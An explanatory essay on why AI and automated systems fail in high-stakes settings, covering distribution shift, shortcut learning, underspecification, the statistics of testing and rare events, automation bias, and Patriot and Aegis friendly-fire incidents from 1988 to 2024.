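# Why AI systems fail in high-stakes use: poor design, inadequate testing and misunderstood limits

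## What it means for an AI system to be fragile

An AI system is fragile, or brittle, when it performs well in the conditions it was built for but fails sharply when they change slightly. Such failures matter most where an error can injure or kill, as in driving, medicine and war. All software can fail in unfamiliar conditions, but machine learning makes the failures harder to foresee. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that the designer of a conventional automatic brake decides in advance how the car will respond to its sensors, and other engineers can review that decision in the code. A system that learns from examples contains no such decision, so its developers have to infer its behaviour from tests, which sample only some of the situations it will meet.

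Fragility remains a problem in newer and stronger models. New Lines Institute's *The Safety-Critical Standard* (2026) argues that complex machine-learning models have no performance guarantees, and that nobody should trust even the most capable ones to work unsupervised where failure would cause harm.

### The Air Force experiment of 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of experimental target-recognition software. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, gave the account in December 2021. The Air Force first gave the software data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Accuracy on the second set was "maybe about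 25 percent", but the software reported about 90% confidence in its answers. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the Air Force's choice of training data.

The evidence is thin because it consists of one officer's spoken summary, with no count of images and no breakdown of the errors. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change caused the poor result. When Military Times cited the episode in 2026, it described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson was talking about a test with a second set of data. The programme was also experimental, and image recognition changes a lot in five years.

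This small experiment is still useful as history because it shows three separate sources of failure. The design was flawed because the training data showed the target from only one kind of viewpoint. Testing the system on more images from the first sensor would have missed the problem, because it would have scored well on them. Operators could also have misunderstood the system's limits, since seeing "90%" beside each answer would have given them good reason to accept a set of answers of which three quarters were wrong.

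These faults tend to reinforce one another. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four cases of military software in use, attributes this to the order of steps in military procurement. Officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the product, and operators try it near the end, when changing the concept costs too much. The study cites research on military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage, before operators have a say. Software can therefore meet every written requirement and still fail its users. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy at first blamed the crew and reported that the software had performed flawlessly, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Whether such a case counts as human error or software failure depends largely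 on whether "working" means meeting the specification or serving the operator.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers train and test a system and the data it receives in use. The usual way of testing a model does not reveal this difference. Developers set aside a random part of a data set, called the hold-out set, train the model on the rest and then score it on the hold-out set. The hold-out examples are new to the model, but they come from the same cameras, places and months as the training examples. The score therefore estimates the error rate on data distributed like the collected data. The user needs the error rate on the data in use, and the score is a guide to it only to the extent that the two distributions agree in the features that affect the model's output.

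An older result from speech recognition shows how large the gap can be. Language Log's *AI is brittle* reproduces figures for a recogniser trained on 60,000 hours of spoken search queries. Its word error rate, roughly the share of words it got wrong, was 4.9% on further search queries, 17.5% on telephone speech, 49.0% on synthetic audiobook speech and 69.1% on YouTube recordings. The audiobook speech was acoustically simpler than the YouTube recordings.

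Changes that a person would barely notice can have the same effect on machine vision. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, lists lane markings partly covered by snow, a traffic sign behind a branch, and a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash. Human drivers fill in the missing part of the line or sign from experience. Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong, but Cummings doubts that this can keep pace, since each new sensor or set of conditions requires another large collection. Armed forces have more trouble collecting examples than car makers do. As Defense One noted, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to find than pictures of pedestrians from every angle, so developers have turned to artificially generated training images.

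Researchers disagree about how sharply performance falls. Lohn tested five image-recognition networks on a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. He degraded the photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked patches, each at ten strengths. Accuracy fell steeply for some kinds of damage, but overall Lohn found a gradual decline, similar to that seen in people. Published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, showed the same pattern. On one set of clearly read sentences, it made errors in 3.1% of words, compared with 5.0% for human transcribers. In real background noise the figures were 21.6% and 11.8%, so the system lost more accuracy than the people did but still got most words right.

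Lohn's and Simpson's findings conflict less than they seem to. A tester who increases blur or noise step by step will usually see performance decline gradually. A new sensor or viewing angle changes the input all at once, so the operator sees the full drop in performance without any smaller declines first.

Lohn's other objection more seriously weakens the idea that these systems are safe as long as they operate within their design limits. In 2020 the best image classifiers still misclassified more than one in a hundred images under ideal conditions. Aviation software standards allow from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion hours for the most critical. If each error counted as a failure, a classifier that processed ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the loosest of these standards. In real systems, a misread image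 does not always cause a failure, because engineers add redundant sensors and other checks, but safety then depends on those checks.

### Accidental cues

A model can also do well in tests for the wrong reason. Training favours any pattern that predicts the right label in the training data, including patterns that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call these unrelated patterns shortcuts, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats many of the known failures of deep learning as symptoms of shortcut learning. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives examples from several fields. Models for diagnosing pneumonia relied on marks that identified the hospital, which help predict the diagnosis when one hospital in the data has more pneumonia patients than another. Image classifiers relied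 on photographers' tags. In a sheet-metal factory, a model for predicting product quality relied on production speed and neglected the forces on the metal.

Even a careful developer can build a fragile system. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) discusses a skin lesion classifier that depended heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and their judgement may have drawn on information that the photograph did not contain. Ink was therefore an excellent predictor, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the hold-out set. But the software is supposed to help doctors reach that judgement, so in a clinic they would use it before drawing any ink.

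*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) partly explains why networks rely on such cues. When several cues in the training data predicted the label equally well, networks relied more on the simple ones, such as colour. The proposed reason is that far more settings of a network's parameters use a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that uses a simple cue.

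Language models have had the same weakness. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use data sets, reports that models trained on reading-comprehension passages with the words scrambled could still produce right answers, so the tests did not measure only comprehension. A hold-out set cannot expose this kind of shortcut, because the hold-out examples contain it too. External validation, which tests a model on data from a place or time that its developers did not use, is more likely to expose it, provided that the new data does not share the same accidental patterns.

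### Underspecification

In the ink case, the data led the model to favour the wrong answer. D'Amour and colleagues identify a different problem, which can arise even when the data permit a good solution. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do about equally well on hold-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting values, then determine which of these models the developers get.

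Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days for which they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only the difference β − 1/D, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, the first epidemic has about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second less than 5%. Choosing between the two forecasts requires outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious, however precisely the early data are fitted.

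D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with identical data and code, changing only the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the spread rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the standard test was almost useless for predicting its rank on the damaged pictures. The spread varied with the type of damage, and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. A larger and more accurate type of model performed much better on damaged pictures, but its copies still diverged.

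The medical version of the experiment is closer to Simpson's. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, by an amount that chance alone would seldom produce (p = 0.007), though the new set held only 287 images. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration on the familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the new one. A model's confidence is a product of training, and checking it on one kind of data does not establish that it is reliable on another. The Air Force's 90% confidence figure may have been accurate for oblique images.

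A test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If developers retrain it, the new model may behave differently in unusual conditions, even with the same data and the same final score. In addition to the usual hold-out score, D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which testers design inputs to probe a specific behaviour that the application requires.

### How much a clean test proves

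Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that all of n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failure can ask how large p could be before a clean run of that length became implausible. If they take 5% as the limit of plausibility, they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. Medical researchers have long used this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula.

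A small test without failures proves little about a system's true failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components and correctly concludes that the true rate could be as high as 13.9%. Three hundred trials without a failure lower that bound to about 1%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, or roughly 4,700 trials if one of them fails. Showing a rate below one failure in a million hours, the level at which automotive safety standards begin, takes three million hours without a failure.

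The bound covers only the conditions that the testers sampled, because the calculation treats each trial as a random draw from the situations in which the system will work. Three thousand correct answers on oblique images would have shown that the Air Force's software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 oblique images, but would have placed no limit on its failure rate for images taken from above. Testing five images from the second sensor would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because a system that is right a quarter of the time gets five answers in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts (0.25^5).

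Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of a test that tries to provoke harmful output depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe system would perform on it. In Kaur's example, a procedure provokes a failure in 90% of attempts on an unsafe system and 10% of attempts on a safe one. A single attempt that provokes no failure then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a 1-in-1,000 harm.

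Even a sample from the right conditions can mislead if it contains them in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Both figures are correct for their samples, but in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Wiesbrock recommends describing the places, inputs, users and tasks the system is meant for, recording how often each occurs, and drawing the test cases from that description.

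A representative sample includes few trials in rare conditions, so it gives a looser bound on the failure rate in those conditions. If 60 of 3,000 clean trials took place in fog, the bound for driving in fog is 3/60, or 5%, whatever the bound for driving in general. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends this kind of separate calculation for age and sex groups in drug trials. Trials may also not be independent. For example, 3,000 video frames from a single flight show much the same scene, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 trials. And a run counts as clean only if the testers would have noticed a failure, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

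Tests are still useful, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling them worthless. A clean run of 299 prompts can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, and existing public test sets are larger than that. But they are orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic failures, and closing that gap takes time that developers may feel they don't have. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in which competition between developers or states ranked among the five most severe AI risks. The survey's definition of that risk included the release of "unsafe and error-prone systems". The ranking reflects expert opinion and does not measure how often developers cut tests short.

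### Rare events

Many systems in high-stakes use are meant to detect something uncommon, such as a disease, a hostile aircraft or a person in the road. Two figures usually describe their accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real cases that set off the alarm, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that do not. If both are 90% and one case in a hundred is real, then out of 10,000 cases the alarm sounds for 90 of the 100 real ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,080 alarms, 90 are correct, or about 8%.

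This share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the real cases are:

(sensitivity × frequency) ÷ [sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)].

If testers had used a set in which half the cases were real, 90% of the same software's alarms would have been correct. Such a set is convenient because real cases are scarce and valuable. In actual use, raising sensitivity to 100% increases the share of correct alarms only to about 9%. Raising specificity to 99% instead increases it to 48%, because nearly all the errors are false alarms from the many harmless cases.

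Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The system in the example is right 90% of the time, but a device that never sounded an alarm would be right 99% of the time. Whether it is good enough for 8% of alarms to be correct depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Giving eleven healthy people a second blood test may be acceptable if it means finding one sick patient early, but firing eleven missiles at harmless aircraft would not be acceptable.

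### The person who decides

Most of these systems are decision-support systems, software that gathers information and suggests or ranks options while a person formally decides. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that armed forces can use such software for almost any decision that involves large amounts of mixed data, not only the choice of targets. The person's authority does not make the software's suggestions more accurate. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that these tools can lead to the misidentification of targets "even where a human remains formally in control".

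A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve its output before it takes effect. The Ukrainian drone makers who spoke to Military Times said that an operator always makes the final decision to strike. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person has the time, information and standing to refuse. Time may be the scarcest of these. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes an Air Force exercise in which AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI tools' plans would not have worked, and someone had to identify them.

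Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An operator may act on a false alarm, or overlook a real danger because no alarm sounded. In 2025 CSET listed it among the human biases that military users of decision-support systems need to understand, especially under stress, and added that language models can make the problem worse by generating made-up justifications for a wrong answer. Experiments have measured how strongly machine advice sways people.

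Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. Trusting a system too little is therefore an error, as is automation bias, or trusting it too much. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that military users have both trusted automation blindly and rejected its advice outright. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot in a trial who switched off an AI assistant before it could support the flight. If the assistant was reliable, the pilot trusted it too little.

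The most important words in the definition are "in the situation." An operator who learned from months of oblique images that the Air Force's software was usually right would have had well-calibrated trust until the sensor changed. After that, the same trust would have been badly calibrated, even though the operator had done nothing differently. To adjust, the operator would need to know what data the software was trained on and notice that conditions had changed. Military test rules call for trials with typical users in realistic conditions, partly to find out whether operators can do this.

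One way the Air Force has responded is by keeping its uses of AI narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, the general in charge of the service's battle-network programmes, argued that in a narrow task operators have a fairly good intuition of what the result should look like and can second-guess the machine. That is plausible for tasks that people could do themselves, only more slowly. It is a much weaker safeguard when the machine is used because nobody can look through the data unaided.

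## Air defence systems that fired on friendly aircraft

Air defence was one of the first military tasks handed to computers because people could not do it fast enough. The US Army's Patriot system fires interceptor missiles from launchers on the ground, and the US Navy's Aegis system fires them from ships. Both have shot down friendly aircraft. Their software classifies what the radar detects using rules that engineers wrote, based on factors such as speed, position and direction of flight, and does not depend on machine learning.

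The failures of these rule-based air defence systems still bear on AI because their operators, like those of newer systems, must decide quickly whether to believe a machine whose workings they cannot follow. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that both neural networks and complicated rule-based systems can grow so complex that trained users, and even the designers, fail to foresee what the systems will do. *Machine Failing* adds that military AI will also be software, and that the armed forces will buy it through much the same procurement system. These accidents are so well documented partly because engineers wrote the rules down, so investigators can trace a wrong classification to the rule that produced it.

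### An automatic mode from another kind of war

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of its crews. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it.

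One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot at that height would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles fly together and are easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the rules were too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 it told units not to use automatic mode. Something like distribution shift can therefore affect rules that were never trained on data.

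The 1991 Gulf War persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode. Crews switched to it against Iraq's Scud missiles because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army regarded the system as a triumph. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. Over the following years the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

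The worst Patriot failure of that war was at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where the system did not stop a Scud that hit a barracks and killed 28 US soldiers. *Machine Failing* traces this to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had already written a correction, but they had given it low priority because they doubted that any crew would run the computer for so long without a restart.

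### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar began to track the Tornado. The software compared the track with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. The crew's screen showed it as a missile coming straight at them.

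Identification friend or foe, or IFF, should have corrected the mistake. A ground station sends a radio query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The battery queried the Tornado and got no answer. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code, Mode 4, was working, and the board concluded that the fault lay in the aircraft, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's equipment before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery could not check it because it had not loaded the codes.

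The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Several people might have prevented the launch. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the air traffic, but the Patriot crew could reach it only by radio through a neighbouring battery because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Planners could have routed returning aircraft with the Patriot positions in mind. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with failed IFF but did not know that theirs had failed.

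Scharre describes the accident as the failure of three independent safeguards: the identification software, the IFF and the human operator, who had to approve the shot. The British findings suggest that they were not independent. The software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the wrong classification. The operator then judged the threat from a screen that depended on both the software and the IFF. In a safety calculation, three independent checks that each miss one error in a hundred would together miss one in a million, but if a single fault can defeat all three, errors get through as often as that fault occurs.

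### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* gives a more specific account, in which Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft and their pulses combined to produce a "ghost" trajectory. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion level, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

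This type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker near the target's predicted position. Hawley believes that the seeker found no ballistic missile there and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The missile hit the jet and killed the pilot. A year earlier, Scharre had called this explanation possible and said that Army investigators still did not know why the missile had hit the jet, so the claim that the seeker locked on to it remains an inference.

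An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that the evidence available after the launch justified aborting the missile. Hawley considers the reprimand unfair and the reasoning hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The new safeguard had also turned a routine order, whose name suggested only preparation, into a command to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

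The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more accidents in that campaign, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at the places Patriot was protecting.

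### Faults in software, testing and training

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board concluded that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

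This is the problem of rare events again. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, and fewer than half of its alarms would have been correct. Patriot did better than that. Two of its eleven engagements were mistakes, or 18%, which is about one for every 20,000 friendly sorties. (*Machine Failing* counts three out of twelve by including a US F-16 on which a Patriot radar locked. Patriot did not fire in that case. The F-16's pilot took the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar, without killing anyone.)

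A rate of one in 20,000 is too low for live trials to measure. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show that the true rate is lower. Simulation is the practical alternative. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in its report for 2005 that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators that load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

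The Army's tests had already exposed the faults behind the Tornado's loss. Operational testing had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to *Machine Failing* the Army neither corrected the problem nor told operators about it in training. Scharre reports that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in exercises. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises and was still puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Hawley blames the Army's inadequate response to the tests on the late testing built into military procurement.

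*Machine Failing* puts most of the blame on this process and on Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. The argument is strong for the classification rules, which were too broad from the start, but weaker for IFF. The article presents IFF as a defect of Patriot, but in the Tornado case the British board found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked and the aircraft's was broken. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI weapons: brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service.

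Training made the faults more dangerous. The British board found that Patriot crews were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave them less practice with false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. Hawley describes courses of rote drills, meant mainly to certify crews for duty. In Hawley's view, people trained by rote are like rule-based software in that they cope with the expected cases and fail on the others. The result was automation bias across the entire organisation, which no operator could be expected to overcome in a minute.

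Better training might not have been enough. The general who asked for Hawley's study wanted to know how to keep people vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom so they would be ready for one minute of panic. Hawley doubts this is possible, because people are very bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right.

Accounts differ somewhat on how much has changed. Scharre states that the Army has since corrected the problems in the system and in training that led to the shootdowns. Hawley, writing a year later, credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong and teaching crews to question its classifications. But Hawley also reports that training had not become much longer, experienced operators still moved on too soon, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

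### How the Navy used a similar system

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot, which its crews had learned to trust, with Aegis, a Navy system whose crews were taught to doubt it. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, label them friendly, unknown or hostile, and can fire without a human command if operators allow it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy gave very similar technology very different roles. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying each contact, even when the computer could do it, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF might be faulty.

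The Patriot and Aegis technology was perhaps less similar than this suggests. Kahn and colleagues' own comparison shows that an Aegis crew can automate each part of the job separately. One setting sends IFF queries to everything within a chosen area, another labels contacts, and another removes false ones, such as weather, from the screen. Another identifies threats but leaves firing to a person, and only the most automatic setting, called Auto-Special, fires unless someone intervenes. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot is that its automatic mode is all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. Part of the Navy's caution therefore came from the design of its equipment.

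That caution did not prevent the deadliest Aegis accident. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian speedboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a fighter descending towards them, and the ship fired about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Kahn and colleagues present this as the opposite of the Patriot accidents because the crew, under extreme stress, failed to use the system's correct data.

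*Machine Failing* disputes the claim that the machine worked properly. The display gave the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare successive readings mentally or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for an indicator of climb and descent but was overruled. A later reconstruction suggests another cause. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who checked the old number would then have received the altitude of a plane that was descending.

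The tests of Aegis had also been too easy. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, gathered its evidence before the accident and published it three weeks afterwards. It found that threats in the trials came from a predictable area, and that crews could guess when an attack was about to start because other aircraft left the range. Sailors who did well in such trials had shown that they could recognise an attack they were expecting, but the danger on the Vincennes was that the crew expected an attack from an aircraft that posed no threat.

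### Can good organisations prevent such accidents?

Two theories give different answers. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal caused the main cooling pumps to shut down. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then another valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. Operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after more than two hours.

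Perrow concluded that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody can list in advance, and tight coupling means that a failure in one part quickly spreads to others, with little slack in which to stop it. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time for discussion, but a complex one needs people on the spot who can use their own judgement. Each accident may be unlikely, but with enough use one will eventually happen.

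High-reliability theory is based on organisations that run complex and dangerous technology with very few accidents, including air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Researchers credit this record to the organisations' habits of studying small failures closely, letting the most experienced person decide regardless of rank, and staying wary when all seems well.

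Hawley finds both theories useful. He calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, and also observes that Patriot units did not work like high-reliability organisations. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents well, since it required a phantom missile, a misunderstood order and an aircraft in the wrong place to coincide. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because exercises and tests had revealed the main weaknesses years earlier.

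*Machine Failing* objects that both theories begin too late, after a system has entered service, and that even an expert Patriot crew would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British inquiry gives some reason to doubt the second claim. It found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and that a proper link to headquarters would have made the crew more likely to recognise it. A crew that waits may die if the missile is real, but real missiles were so rare that the Army could reasonably have trained its crews to accept more of that risk.

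A single accident can hardly settle the dispute, because supporters of Perrow expect occasional disasters however well people work, and supporters of high-reliability theory can reply that any organisation that had one was not reliable enough. Comparing their advice is more useful. Supporters of high-reliability theory recommend better habits and training. Perrow thought these help, but that society still has to choose, for some systems, between living with the risk, shutting them down and redesigning them radically.

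Scharre accepts Perrow's view that some failures will happen, and argues that designers of autonomous weapons should therefore limit the harm each failure can do. Human operators did not prevent either Patriot shootdown, but they stopped the firing afterwards. A fully autonomous Patriot could have kept attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles, and every other battery with the same software would have had the same flaw. People make mistakes too, but thousands of people are unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

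### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, an Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet. The case is a hard test of the favourable view of Aegis, because the Navy's practice of leaving decisions to people was supposed to guard against such errors. The cruiser was also escorting an aircraft carrier, and carriers are a standard example of high reliability.

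USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group of ships, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi movement in the Red Sea. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructs the night of 21 December from the Navy's investigation. The group launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to express concern.

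By late evening the jets were returning to the carrier. Observers on Gettysburg believed they had all landed, and the crew's system listed two still in the air as "unknown" instead of friendly. The crew took them for anti-ship missiles. Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. the cruiser fired a missile at each. The two people in the first F/A-18 ejected before the missile struck, and rescuers picked them up. The second jet accelerated away, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A lawyer on the group's staff had noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile at 11.25, but the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

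Much of the equipment that should have identified the jets was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Link 16 had been cutting out for weeks. IFF failed in several ways, sometimes showing outdated information or not matching a reply to the right contact. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account that the identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before it fired so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

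Aegis crews had not been told how often their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment failed, so they could not judge how likely a silent contact was to be hostile. The 1991 training manual told them that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, they must assume that a contact was an enemy. Suppose that 100 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile approach a ship, and that the missile never replies. If the equipment misses one friendly reply in 100, about one friendly aircraft and the missile will seem silent, and a crew that treats silent contacts as enemies will be right about half the time. If it misses one in five, about 20 friendly aircraft and the missile will seem silent, and the crew will be wrong about 95% of the time.

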